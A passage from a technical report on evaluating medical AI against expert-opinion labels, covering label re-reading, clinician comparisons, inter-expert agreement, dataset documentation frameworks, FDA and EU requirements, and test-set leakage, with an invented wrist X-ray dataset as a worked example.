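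Ophthalmologists who could not see the earlier results then re-read a random sample of the disputed photographs. The graders were wrong about 560 (63.6%) of the 880 photographs that they had called positive and the AI negative, most often because of severe short-sightedness, which also changes how the retina looks. They were wrong about 140 (5.2%) of the 2,710 that they had called negative and the AI positive, often because they had missed scars from laser treatment.

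If these rates hold for all the disputed photographs, about 8,900 labels were wrong, or 1.2% of the total. Correcting for these errors raised the AI's estimated sensitivity from 79.6% to 92.1% and its specificity from 91.6% to 92.1%. (The abstract gives 92.5% and 98.5%, which are the AI's earlier laboratory results.) This small error rate had a large effect on sensitivity because only 6% of the photographs had a positive label. About 5,900 of the errors were among those 45,740 positive labels, so roughly 13% of them were wrong.

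### Re-reading agreed cases as well

Wang and colleagues treated every photograph on which the AI and the graders agreed as correctly labelled. They tested this assumption in a smaller trial. Among 200 photographs that both had called positive, 2.5% of the labels were wrong, and among 1,000 that both had called negative, 0.1% were wrong. They judged these rates too low to matter and left them out of the correction.

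Counting the errors that the AI and the graders shared lowers the AI's sensitivity from 92.1% to 90.5%. The 2.5% rate implies about 910 shared false alarms among the 36,401 agreed positives, and the 0.1% rate implies about 630 missed cases of disease among the 632,457 agreed negatives. The 0.1% rate is very imprecise because it comes from a single error in 1,000 photographs, and its 95% interval reaches about 0.56%. At that rate, both the AI and the graders would have missed about 3,500 diseased eyes, and the AI's sensitivity would be about 85%. The true gain from correcting the labels could therefore be less than half of the reported 12.5 points.

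To fix this, the team plans the check in advance and includes it in the estimate. The team re-reads all the disputed cases, or a random sample of them, along with separate random samples of the agreed positives and agreed negatives. It then weights each re-read case by the number of cases it represents, as in the earlier weighting for verification bias.

In the 10,000-case example with fully shared errors, a team might re-read all 50 disputed patients, 200 of the 1,350 that both sides call positive, and 2,000 of the 8,600 that both call negative. On average, 67 of the 200 would be healthy, and each represents 6.75 patients, so about 450 of the 1,350 are false alarms. About 12 of the 2,000 would have the disease, and each represents 4.3 patients, so about 50 of the 8,600 are missed cases. The estimated sensitivity and specificity would both be 95%, after 2,250 re-readings instead of 10,000.

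The sample of agreed negatives needs to be large because missed disease is rare among them. If the team re-read only 400, it would find no missed disease about 9% of the time, and in those cases it would report a sensitivity of 100%. Oversampling the cases on which the AI was nearly undecided, as described earlier, reduces the number needed.

Re-readers should receive the disputed and agreed cases mixed in random order, without the AI's answer, the original label or any sign of which group a case belongs to. A re-reader who knows that every case in a batch is disputed will expect to find mistakes, and one who sees that the AI and the first expert agree will be reluctant to contradict both.

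People who re-check labels need better evidence than the original labellers had, where it exists. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues say more research is needed on whether re-testing some agreed cases removes the bias that comes from re-testing only the disagreements. It may not, because a re-reader may repeat the mistakes of the AI and the first labeller. Another dentist looking at the same X-ray will usually miss a lesion that the AI and the first dentist missed, so for agreed cases the team should spend its money on cone-beam CT scans of a sample instead of another opinion.

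## Comparing AI with clinicians when the experts disagree

Developers often claim that an AI performs as well as clinicians. To test this, evaluators give the AI and a group of clinicians the same cases and score both against the same labels. If the labels are expert opinions, the scores depend partly on who gave those opinions and how often experts disagree about such cases.

### Why readers should not set the labels

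In its guidance on software that marks possible abnormalities in radiology images, the FDA says that the clinicians who set the reference standard should not also be the readers. A reader who helped set a label is partly compared with their own answer.

In the earlier majority-vote example, three experts with independent errors, each with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, label 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease. Measured against the vote, each of the three has a sensitivity of 81.8%. An equally skilled AI, or a fourth expert with the same skill who took no part in the vote, has a measured sensitivity of 64.6%. The panel member appears 17 percentage points more sensitive than the AI, although the two are equally accurate, because the panel member's own answer becomes the label whenever the other two experts disagree. This is a form of incorporation bias.

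*Effects of a comprehensive brain computed tomography deep learning model* used three separate groups of radiologists. A group of 143 in Vietnam labelled the scans, and the team combined their labels by the Dawid–Skene method. Three neuroradiologists in Australia then adjudicated the labels for the test cases. Another 32 Vietnamese radiologists read those cases without the AI and, at least four months later, with it. Because the groups were separate, no reader was scored against their own answers. However, the 143 also labelled the AI's training data, so the AI may have learned labelling habits that remain in the test labels and that the 32 readers do not share.

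A team with few specialists can score each one against the others. Park, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases*, had three retina specialists grade 6,904 photographs of the back of the eye. To score one specialist, they used the answer on which the other two agreed and dropped the photographs on which those two differed. For age-related macular degeneration, which damages central vision, this removed between 6.1% and 11.6% of the photographs. The published figures give these counts for the disease:

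| Specialist | Photographs both colleagues called positive | Specialist also called positive | Sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 560 | 552 | 98.6% |
| 2 | 854 | 552 | 64.6% |
| 3 | 588 | 552 | 93.9% |

Every row includes the same 552 photographs, which all three specialists called positive. A specialist's sensitivity therefore depends only on how many photographs they alone called negative. Specialist 2 alone called 302 photographs negative, and the method counts all of them as misses, although specialist 2 may have been right about some.

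The labels and the set of photographs also change from row to row, so the three sensitivities are not strictly comparable. Evaluators can still compare an AI fairly with one specialist by scoring both on the same photographs against the same two colleagues' labels. Park and colleagues also calculated how much the exclusions could matter by counting every dropped photograph as right, then as wrong.

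### The score to expect from an expert

Even a reader who had no part in the labelling will score badly if experts often disagree about the cases. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty*, work out how badly. Suppose that a share p of experts would give the majority answer on each case in a dataset. Another expert with similar training then matches the majority label with probability p, as if tossing a biased coin, so the expert's expected score is p. The chance of matching at least r of N labels is

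P(at least r) = Σ C(N, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = r to k = N

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases from N. This gives:

| Share of experts who give the majority answer | Expected score | Chance of 80 or more right out of 100 | Chance of 8 or more right out of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50% | Less than 1 in a billion | 5% |
| 60% | 60% | About 1 in 60,000 | 17% |
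| 90% | 90% | Over 99% | 93% |

A competent specialist will almost never score at least 80 out of 100 when specialists agree with each other on 60% of cases, but almost always will when they agree on 90%. In HealthBench, pairs of physicians disagreed on 22.5% of judgements, so a physician scored against one colleague could expect about 77.5%.

On a dataset with 60% agreement, someone answering at random would score 50%, only 10 points below a specialist. An AI that matches clinicians on such a dataset may therefore be much weaker than they are.

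Scores that focus on positive cases, such as F1, also fall when the finding is rare. If m is the share of cases with a positive label and p is the chance that an expert agrees with any given label, the expert's expected F1 is 2mp / (2mp + 1 − p). With 90% agreement, this is 0.90 if half the labels are positive, 0.64 if 10% are, and 0.15 if 1% are.

### The chest X-ray test

Elangovan and colleagues checked this on the 500 chest X-rays mentioned earlier, which five radiologists had labelled independently. They took the majority answer as the label and used three other radiologists as readers. Averaged across the findings, the readers were 63% accurate on X-rays where the labellers split 3–2 and 95% accurate where the labellers were unanimous. The formula predicts 60% and 100%.

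The team then compared the readers with three general-purpose AI models from 2025. These are the results for one of them, Gemini 3 Preview, with the readers' average given first in each pair:

| Finding | F1, all 500 X-rays | F1, unanimous X-rays | Accuracy, all 500 | Accuracy, unanimous | Unanimous X-rays (positive) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enlarged heart (cardiomegaly) | 0.68 / 0.66 | 0.70 / 0.35 | 81% / 75% | 98% / 91% | 162 (6) |
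| Support devices, such as tubes | 0.93 / 0.78 | 0.98 / 0.76 | 93% / 72% | 98% / 72% | 345 (158) |
| Lung opacity | 0.86 / 0.81 | 0.96 / 0.89 | 86% / 81% | 96% / 89% | 269 (142) |

For an enlarged heart, the F1 gap between the readers and the model grew from 0.02 on all the X-rays to 0.35 on those with unanimous labels. Elangovan and colleagues take this as a sign that the overall score hid the model's weakness.

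The size of that jump is misleading, because only six of the 162 unanimous X-rays showed an enlarged heart. The model found four of the six and wrongly flagged 13 others. The readers found 4.7 on average and wrongly flagged about two. With so few positive cases, 13 false alarms lower F1 sharply. If the error rates stayed the same but 30% of these X-rays were positive, as in the full set, the F1 gap would be about 0.14. The accuracy gap grew only from 6 points to 7.

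Support devices provide better evidence, because 158 of the 345 X-rays with unanimous labels were positive. The model's accuracy was 26 points below the readers' on those 345, but only 5 points below on the 50 X-rays that split the labellers 3–2. The model reported a device on about half of the X-rays unanimously labelled as having none. A dataset made up mostly of disputed X-rays would have largely hidden this fault.

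### Testing the assumptions

The formula treats the share of labellers who gave the majority answer as the share of all experts who would give it. With five labellers, this overstates agreement. If all experts were evenly divided on a case, the majority among five labellers would still average 69%, because it is always at least three out of five.

A small panel can also choose the less common answer. Suppose that for each case in a dataset, 60% of all radiologists would say yes. A randomly chosen panel of five would have a "yes" majority on only 68% of cases, so another radiologist would match the panel's labels 54% of the time. An AI that always gave the more common answer would match them 68% of the time. Elangovan and colleagues say that models may outscore humans on disputed cases through chance variation in the labels. An AI trained on many radiologists' labels could also outscore individual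 radiologists consistently, by learning the most common opinion. This would make it better at predicting a panel's labels, but better at diagnosis only if the most common opinion is usually right.

The assumption that labellers and readers have similar training may also be wrong. Shamshoian and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of panel can matter a great deal in *Examination of Pathologist AI Interactions and Their Impact on Pathologist Accuracy*, the breast pathology study mentioned earlier.

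Elangovan and colleagues also tested the formula on 201,079 breast screening results from Germany. Two doctors had read each case, and a third opinion settled disagreements. There was no separate reader to compare with the AI, so the team used a randomly chosen answer from one of the labelling doctors. That answer matches the label on every unanimous case and on about two-thirds of the others, whatever the doctors' skill. Its scores of 100% and 67% therefore don't independently support the formula, and they overstate the doctors' accuracy in the comparison with the AI.

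The main limit of testing on unanimous cases is that they may be the easy ones. For example, a large fracture might get five votes and a hairline fracture two or three. Poor performance on unanimous cases is strong evidence against an AI, because experts find those answers plain. But an AI that does well on them may still miss early or subtle disease, which is often what a hospital wants help with. Unanimous labels can also be wrong, as the parotid study showed.

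Evaluators should therefore report disputed cases separately, or keep them in the score with soft labels.

Elangovan and colleagues recommend breaking results down by expert agreement whenever the overall score is below 80%. One reason they give is that random answers would rarely reach 80% on 30 cases. The chance is below 0.1%; their figure of 2% is the chance of reaching 70%. A fixed threshold is unsafe for rare findings, because a program that answered "no" to all 162 unanimous heart X-rays would have an accuracy of 96%, higher than the AI model's 91%. It is better to give the breakdown whatever the overall score.

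### AI help and two sets of labels for knee X-rays

Choosing a different panel can also change the result of a study that compares people with and without AI help. In the knee X-ray study described earlier, Baltay and colleagues scored the students' answers against the collection's own labels and against a new panel, which graded 23 of the 50 images as doubtful. An odds ratio above 1 in this table means that students were right more often with the AI:

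| Images | Labels | Odds ratio | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 50 | Collection | 1.23 | 0.002 |
| 23 doubtful | Collection | 1.37 | Below 0.001 |
| 27 clear | Collection | 1.14 | 0.087 |
| 27 clear | New panel | 1.16 | 0.178 |
| All 50 | New panel, doubtful counted as healthy | 1.02 | 0.841 |
| All 50 | New panel, doubtful counted as arthritis | 1.11 | 0.271 |

The benefit was significant against the collection's labels on all 50 images, but not against the new panel's labels on the 27 clear ones. The benefit shrank because the doubtful images were removed, not because the labels changed: on the same 27 images, the odds ratio was almost the same with the collection's own labels. The benefit is also small in the last two rows, which keep every image and change only the labels.

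The study does not rule out a benefit from the AI. The odds ratio of 1.16 has a 95% interval of 0.93 to 1.45, which includes the original 1.23. Two other tests on the clear images found a small benefit that was just significant (p = 0.037 and 0.046). Those images were also a poor test of skill, because 21 of the 27 showed arthritis. A student who always answered "arthritis" would have scored 77.8%, about the same as the students scored without the AI.

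The new panel also has weaknesses. Its kappa before discussion was low, at 0.18, partly because of small differences on the five-grade scale. 84% of the grades were within one step of each other, but kappa was still only 0.38 for whether arthritis was present. The panel settled disagreements by discussion without a fixed rule, and some images with the same initial grades ended up with different final grades.

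The panel also graded more severely than the collection, with an average of 1.43 instead of 1.22 on a scale from 0 to 4. Of the 25 images labeled healthy in the collection, the panel called 14 doubtful and five arthritic. Of the 25 labeled arthritic, it called nine doubtful and none healthy. The panel may have corrected missed disease or just had a lower threshold for calling an X-ray abnormal. Both sets of labels come from people reading X-rays, so nobody can tell which is closer to the truth. Baltay and colleagues reasonably claim only that the conclusions depended on which expert reference was used.

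Whether doubtful images counted as healthy or as arthritis also changed the kind of harm the AI seemed to cause. When they counted as healthy, students made 354 errors by accepting a wrong answer from the AI, and 247 of these were false alarms. When they counted as arthritis, students made 533 such errors, all of them missed cases of arthritis.

### Agreement with a future expert

Evaluators can estimate how often an AI would agree with another qualified expert, which avoids treating one panel's answer as the truth. Olayinka did this for the cell-nucleus AI described earlier, using 1,144 selected locations on the slides and the answers of five pathologists.

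The method first estimates how likely pathologists are to mark a nucleus at each location, and how much they vary, both in their overall tendency to mark nuclei and in their decisions at particular locations. It then simulates a new pathologist, assuming that pathologists in general vary as much as these five do. The chance of agreement at each location is the probability that the new pathologist makes the same decision as the AI, to mark a nucleus or not. The estimated agreement is the average of these probabilities over all locations.

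The pathologists had labelled the slides twice, once without software suggestions and once with suggestions from software other than the AI under evaluation. They changed their answer in 1,018 of the 5,188 pairs of judgements (19.6%). Of these changes, 515 moved towards the AI's answer and 503 moved away from it, so the average agreement with the AI was 54.7% both times.

The suggestions may not have caused these changes. Every pathologist worked without suggestions first, so experience and ordinary inconsistency could also have contributed. The result does show that an average can stay stable while individual labels change.

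Estimated agreement with a future pathologist was 52.8% in a model that used only the pathologists' answers, and 57.9% in one that assumed the AI and the pathologists found the same nuclei hard to detect. Leaving out one of the five slides at a time gave second estimates ranging from 50% to 65%. The estimated difference between the two labelling rounds varied much less and was mostly within about one percentage point of zero. But in simulations where the link between the AI's answers and the pathologists' changed between rounds, neither model's 95% interval ever contained the true difference.

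An agreement of 55% is also hard to interpret without a baseline. The pathologists marked a nucleus in about 83% of their judgements, so a program that marked one everywhere would have agreed with them about 83% of the time. To compare the AI with clinicians, evaluators would have to estimate how often one pathologist would agree with a new pathologist judging the same locations. If the AI matched that figure, the result would show only that it agrees with pathologists as often as they agree with each other.

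### What a claim of "expert-level" performance needs

Evaluators who claim expert-level performance have to specify which experts they mean. In the retina study, an AI with a sensitivity of 80% for macular degeneration would have done better than one specialist and worse than two others. Evaluators should therefore publish each reader's result as well as the average. The FDA advises choosing readers who represent the clinicians who will use the product, and warns that a few people from one clinic may not be representative.

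The uncertainty estimate also has to account for the choice of readers. Park and colleagues simulated a workflow in which the AI cleared some photographs and specialists read the rest. For macular degeneration, specificity rose significantly for each of the three specialists, by an average of 1.6 percentage points. Treating the three as a sample of all specialists gave a 95% interval for the change of −3.6 to 6.8 percentage points.

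The test conditions may also affect the readers more than the AI. The FDA guidance notes that readers may change their behaviour if they realise that disease is more common in the study than in practice, or because they know that their answers won't affect any patient's care. Readers who normally see a patient's history or earlier scans should have them in the study, unless the claim is only about reading single images.

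Finding no significant difference between an AI and clinicians does not show that they are equal. Suppose that, among 100 patients with a disease, clinicians find 90 and an AI finds 85, with independent errors. The difference is not statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 14 percentage points worse for the AI to 4 points better. Evaluators should decide in advance how large a shortfall would be acceptable and show that the interval excludes any larger shortfall. If the limit is 5 points, they would need about 277 patients with the disease, even if the AI and the clinicians both found exactly 90% of them.

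When experts set the labels, a study should report results at each level of expert agreement, with the number of labellers per case and the number of positive and negative cases at each level. An AI that performs as well as clinicians only on disputed cases has not reached expert level. If it also performs as well on unanimous cases, the developer can claim that it agrees with experts as well as other experts do. To claim that it diagnoses disease as well as they do, the developer needs a reference standard that does not depend on expert opinion of the same images.

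## Documenting a validation dataset

The checks in earlier sections need information that only the team that built the dataset has. An outsider who downloads 1,000 images and a column of labels can't tell whether the experts saw the AI's answers or how many cases the team dropped. Documentation supplies that information, and each entry exposes particular errors:

| Entry | What to record | Error a reader can detect |
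| --- | --- | --- |
| Intended use | Target condition, patients, setting, uses to avoid | Labels for a different condition from the one claimed |
| Source and dates | Hospitals, equipment, period | Data that no longer match current practice |
| Inclusion rules | How the team picked cases; exclusions, with counts | Missing hard cases; positives and negatives from different places |
| Prevalence and enrichment | Share of positives before and after selection; sampling fractions | Positive results that look more trustworthy than they would be in practice |
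| Subgroups | Positives and negatives in each group | Groups too small to support a score |
| Reference method | Evidence behind each label, and why the team chose it | Same-image labels used to support a claim about disease; verification bias |
| Labellers | Number per case, qualifications, share of the work | One person's habits dominating; readers scored against their own answers |
| Information available | Images, history, reports, AI suggestions | Incorporation bias; automation bias |
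| Instructions | The full document, with borderline examples | Thresholds that differ from the user's |
| Agreement | Vote counts and kappa for each finding, before discussion | Unreliable findings hidden in an average |
| Adjudication | The rule, who decided, which cases they saw | One dominant expert; re-reading of disputed cases only |
| Indeterminate and missing cases | Counts, reasons, treatment in the analysis | Accuracy raised by leaving cases out |
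| Individual labels | Each expert's first answer, without names | Split votes presented as certain |
| Overlap with training data | Shared patients, hospitals, labellers and software | Memorised cases; shared errors |
| Versions and corrections | Version number, date, every changed label and the reason | Comparison of scores from different versions |
| Access and privacy | Who holds the data, who may use them, how the team protects identities | Repeated tuning on the test cases |

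The team should draft these entries before labelling starts, because some are impossible to reconstruct afterwards. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) similarly advises dataset creators to read all its questions before collecting data, while they can still change the plan.

### What the main frameworks ask about labels

Four frameworks cover much of what to document about a validation dataset. STARD-AI and the 2024 version of CLAIM are checklists for papers reporting a study. Datasheets for Datasets is a template for describing any dataset, medical or not. STANDING Together concerns health datasets and bias between groups of patients. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) presents the 29 STANDING Together recommendations, 18 of them on documentation. They were developed in consultation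 with more than 350 people from 58 countries.

The table below shows which topics each framework names explicitly. A general request to describe the labelling in full does not count as a "yes".

| Topic | STARD-AI | CLAIM 2024 | Datasheets | STANDING Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labellers' expertise | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Labelling instructions | No | Yes | No | No |
| What labellers could see | Yes | No | No | No |
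| Agreement between labellers | No | Yes | No | No |
| How the team settled disagreements | No | Yes | No | No |
| Indeterminate cases | Yes | No | No | No |
| Known errors or bias in the labels | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Division into training and test cases | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| New versions of the dataset | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Each expert's own labels | No | No | No | No |

CLAIM has the most specific guidance on reporting how people labelled the data. Tejani and colleagues want authors to state the number and qualifications of the labellers, supply the training materials, and report variation both between labellers and within each labeller's repeated answers. They also want example images for any subjective grade, such as "mild" or "severe", that reviewers can inspect. Finally, they want authors to explain why they chose the reference standard over the alternatives and what errors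 it may contain.

Unlike CLAIM, STARD-AI requires authors to report how they handled indeterminate results from the AI or the reference standard, and whether the people who set the reference standard had seen the AI's results or clinical information. *AUDIT-AI*, a study protocol mapped to STARD-AI, marks which STARD-AI items are new. Of the 18 new or modified items, 14 are new, including one on who labelled the data, what experience they had, and whether they labelled it during care or afterwards. The items on the reference standard are unchanged from the 2015 STARD checklist, which was not written for AI.

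Neither checklist addresses the gap that Alkhattab and Bokhary found, so authors also need to state whether each label was based on any information the AI did not receive.

Under the STANDING Together recommendations, dataset creators should state who chose the label categories, how they generated the labels, and which labels have a high risk of bias. Alderman and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that used past healthcare costs as a label for how much care a patient needed. It underestimated illness in Black patients because the health system had spent less on them. Agreement statistics would not have revealed the problem, because two clerks could have copied the same costs without error.

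Gebru and colleagues' questions are the most useful for documenting what happens after release. They cover known errors, a published list of corrections, whether the creators will fix labels, and what will happen to older versions. Another question covers whether the creators kept the "raw" data. None of the four frameworks explicitly calls for each expert's own answers, which are needed for soft labels, the Dawid–Skene method and any later check of the agreement figures. A team that adds only one item to the standard checklists should add a file of these answers.

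### Whether authors comply

*Self-reporting with checklists in AI research on medical imaging*, a summary from the European Society of Radiology, describes a review of 118 papers that cited the earlier version of CLAIM. Only 12 (10%) supplied a completed checklist, and another 70 (59%) merely mentioned following it. When the reviewers compared the claims with the papers, an average of 81% of the items matched (range 57% to 93%), which leaves about eight items on a 42-item checklist that did not.

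Even completed forms therefore need checking. The review covered papers that cited CLAIM, so their authors knew of it, and compliance may be lower in other papers. In the dental audit described earlier, 27 of 44 studies gave no agreement figure for their own labels.

A blank entry is also hard to interpret. One research team left nine entries blank when it filled in the *STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* for its own study, including the sample size, the analysis of errors and bias, and the availability of the data. The team may have skipped this work, done it without reporting it, or thought the items irrelevant. CLAIM now avoids this ambiguity by offering "yes", "no" and "not applicable", and encourages authors to explain the last two. Alderman and colleagues suggest treating missing information as a limitation of the dataset, which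 gives creators a reason to fill in the entry.

Some of the causes are practical. When Gebru and colleagues tested their questions with product teams, the teams tended to avoid legal and ethical questions grouped in one section, so the researchers spread them across the other sections. They also expect teams to write datasheets only if the task fits into their existing work. A labelling platform can help by automatically recording the dates, each person's answers and the version of the instructions. People still have to write the explanations, and Gebru and colleagues oppose automating the whole datasheet because its main purpose is to make creators think about their choices.

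### What regulators ask for

The draft guidance in the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) tells companies what to include when they apply to sell an AI device. Its section on data management covers every row of the table above except the last. For a reference standard based on clinicians' opinions, the FDA wants:

- the grading protocol, and the information the clinicians received
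- their number and qualifications, how the company blinded them, and how it combined or adjudicated their answers
- the variation between clinicians or within one clinician's answers, and whether it is within accepted limits for the task
- the uncertainty in the reference standard, and the treatment of unclear or missing results
- a detailed plan for dealing with wrong labels.

The FDA also recommends that labellers work without knowing each other's decisions. Test data should generally come from different hospitals than the development data, and the company should describe how it kept the test data away from the developers. Developers may remove incorrect or incomplete records from their training data, but they should process test data only in ways that match real use. A company that deleted blurred images from the test set would have to show that the finished product rejects such images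 too.

These recommendations are not binding. The document is a January 2025 draft marked as not for implementation, and the FDA says that "should" in its guidance means a recommendation. Companies may use another approach that satisfies the law. An undated FDA agenda lists the final version on the "B-list" of planned guidance, below the "A-list". Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported in October that AI guidance was among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

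American statutes and regulations are binding. They include the rule mentioned earlier that developers of certain radiology software must test enough cases from important subsets, and a law that requires plans for recruiting diverse participants in studies of certain devices. These rules have limited reach because the FDA regulates only some healthcare AI as medical devices, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains. The FDA has not settled its approach to devices built on generative AI, such as language models, and in August 2026 it issued a discussion paper asking for comments on how to evaluate them before sale (FDA, 2026).

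Article 10 of the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 requires the testing data for high-risk systems to be relevant, representative enough for the purpose and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. As adopted, the Act counts AI medical devices as high-risk if an outside body must assess them before sale. Annex IV requires developers to document the labelling procedures for training data and the main characteristics of testing data. The Act sets no minimum number of labellers or minimum kappa.

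In the EU AI Act, "validation data" means the data developers use to tune a model, so the datasets in this report fall under "testing data". The start date of the Act's duties for high-risk systems may have changed, because the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025.

### Versions and corrections

Public datasets tend to contain wrong labels, and correcting them changes the scores. Every model that auditors graded on MedCalc-Bench scored higher with the recalculated labels, so a score on that test means little unless the label version is reported with it.

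Each release should therefore have a number, a date, a permanent identifier, and a file that lists every changed label, its old and new values, the reason for the change, and who noticed the error. The team should rescore the systems it has already tested and keep the old version available so that others can reproduce earlier results. Gebru and colleagues recommend a new datasheet with each new version. If the dataset is private, the team can publish a digital fingerprint, which is a short code calculated from the file. The code changes if anyone alters a single label, so an auditor can later use it to confirm that the file is the one that produced the published scores.

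The reason for each correction also matters. If users report only the labels that their own AI disagreed with, correcting those labels amounts to discrepant analysis and introduces the bias described earlier. To counter this bias, the team can re-read a random sample of labels that nobody has questioned whenever it makes corrections.

### Public and hidden test sets

Anyone can check a public test set, which is how doctors and researchers found the faults in several datasets described earlier. But developers can also train on it, deliberately or not. Companies train general-purpose models on huge collections of web pages, which may include a benchmark's questions, images or answers. Copies of an image may also circulate under other names, and one patient's scans may appear in two collections.

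If a model has memorised a share m of the test answers and answers the rest at its true accuracy, its measured accuracy is m + (1 − m) × true accuracy. A model that is right 80% of the time and has memorised a fifth of the answers would score 84%. The memorised answers include incorrect labels. In the 10,000-case example, an AI that reproduced every label would score 100%, although its true sensitivity and specificity would be those of the reference standard, 90% and 95%.

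Developers can also adapt to a test set without seeing it. Suppose a company submits 20 versions of an AI, each with a true sensitivity of 90%, to a hidden set with 150 positive cases. If the versions make unrelated errors, the best one will score about 94% by luck, compared with about 92% if the company submits three. Similar versions make many of the same errors, so the real effect would be smaller, but a limit on submissions still helps. This will matter more as products change after approval. The FDA's final guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers plans in which a company describes future changes to its AI in advance, and the company may want to test each change on the same cases.

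The frameworks differ on data sharing. Tejani and colleagues encourage authors to share their data and publish how they split it into training and test cases, so that researchers can compare results on a common test. The FDA wants test data kept away from developers, because a regulator needs to test a product on cases the company has not already used.

When the test cases are hidden, outsiders can't check the labels for errors, and a company whose AI scores badly can't tell whether the AI or the labels were wrong. A dataset owner can reduce this problem by splitting the cases at random and publishing one half, with all the documentation, while an independent body holds the other half.

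Comparing accuracy on the public and hidden halves can also reveal leakage. Suppose each half has 450 cases, and an AI is right on 94% of the public half and 85% of the hidden half. Without leakage, chance differences between the halves would have a standard deviation of about 2 points, so a 9-point gap is strong evidence that something is wrong. The RSNA chest X-ray benchmark has only 100 cases in each half, so the standard deviation would be about 4.3 points, and a gap of 9 points or more would arise by chance about 4% of the time.

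An outside expert should also re-read some of the hidden cases. If the expert checks 100 random cases against better evidence and finds no wrong label, up to about 3% of the labels could still be wrong.

Privacy also limits what can be published. Evaluators need attributes such as age, ethnic group and hospital, but a combination of them can identify a patient with a rare disease. Alderman and colleagues recommend publishing group totals instead of individual attributes when patients could be identified. The data holder can then calculate accuracy for each group and release only the results.

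### A completed record

The record below is for an invented dataset. A company that sells fracture-detection software built it with three hospitals.

| Entry | Harbour Wrist X-ray Test Set |
| --- | --- |
| Intended use | Testing AI that marks suspected wrist fractures in adults in emergency departments, for a doctor to check. Not for children |
| Source and dates | Hospitals A, B and C, January 2023 to December 2024 |
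| Inclusion rules | First wrist X-ray of every adult with an injury: 12,400. Excluded: 310 in plaster casts, 90 unreadable files |
| Prevalence and enrichment | Random 300 of 2,400 patients whose original report mentioned a fracture; random 600 of the other 9,600. Labels: 306 present, 582 absent, 12 indeterminate. Estimated prevalence before enrichment: 22% |
| Subgroups | Positives by age: 92 under 40, 104 aged 40 to 64, 110 aged 65 or over. By hospital: A 178, B 110, C 18. Ethnic group unknown for 41% of patients |
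| Reference method | Radiologists read the same X-rays as the AI. "Present" means visible on the X-ray. MRI results exist for 30 patients labelled absent, because their doctors still suspected a fracture; nine had one |
| Labellers | Three radiologists (R1 to R3) with 6, 11 and 19 years' experience, who each read all 900 |
| Information available | X-rays, age and sex; no reports and no AI output |
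| Instructions | Eight pages with 24 borderline examples, published with the data |
| Agreement | Before discussion, 250 cases had three "yes" votes, 50 had two, 60 had one and 540 had none. Fleiss' kappa: 0.82 |
| Adjudication | Two rounds of anonymous discussion for the 110 split cases, then a decision by a specialist in hand imaging |
| Indeterminate and missing cases | 12 that the specialist could not settle; kept and tagged. No missing labels |
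| Individual labels | First answers of R1 to R3 |
| Overlap with training data | No shared patients. Hospital A supplied the training data, and R1 and R2 labelled them |
| Versions and corrections | 1.0, March 2026. 1.1, September 2026: review changed five labels to "present" and two to "absent" |
| Access and privacy | Random half public, without names or dates. Hospital B holds the rest and runs each company's models up to three times a year |

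This dataset is documented better than most, but a reviewer would still have many questions. Suppose the company reports that its AI flags 275 of the 306 fractures and 45 of the 582 wrists without a fracture, which gives a sensitivity of 89.9% and a specificity of 92.3%.

If the company claims that its AI detects all fractures, not just those that show on an X-ray, the labels don't support the claim. MRI found nine more fractures, and if the AI missed them all, its sensitivity falls to 87.3% (275 of 315). Doctors ordered MRI only when they suspected a fracture, so other patients labelled as having no fracture may have one too. If 5% of the 582 patients with that label had a fracture and the AI missed them all, its sensitivity would be about 82%. MRI scans of a random sample of these patients would show roughly how many fractures the labels missed.

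**Which labels did the September review cover?** If it covered only cases where the company's AI disagreed with the label, all seven changes favoured the AI. With the version 1.0 labels, the AI's sensitivity would have been 89.1% (270 of 303) and its specificity 91.5% (535 of 585). The changes are small here, but the reviewer should also ask how anyone at the company saw labels in the half of the dataset that hospital B holds.

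**How does the AI do at hospitals B and C alone?** Hospital A supplied all the training data and 58% of the fractures in the test set, so the AI may have adapted to that hospital's equipment. Hospital C has only 18 fractures, too few for a precise estimate by itself. If the AI found 16 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from 67% to 97%.

The individual labels in the public half make it easy to test whether the AI has learned the habits of R1 and R2. The reviewer can score the AI against each radiologist's first answers. If it agrees much less with R3, who did not label the training data, than with R1 and R2, the main score is probably too high.

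The company left out the 12 indeterminate cases. If all 12 were fractures that the AI missed, sensitivity would be 86.5% (275 of 318). The record gives only the total number of unreadable files, 90, so a reviewer would also want to know whether they came mainly from one hospital or one old machine.

In the test set, 275 of the AI's 320 positive results are correct, or 86%. At the 22% prevalence among the original patients, and with the same sensitivity and specificity, about 77% would be correct. The reviewer can calculate this lower figure only because the company recorded how it selected the cases.
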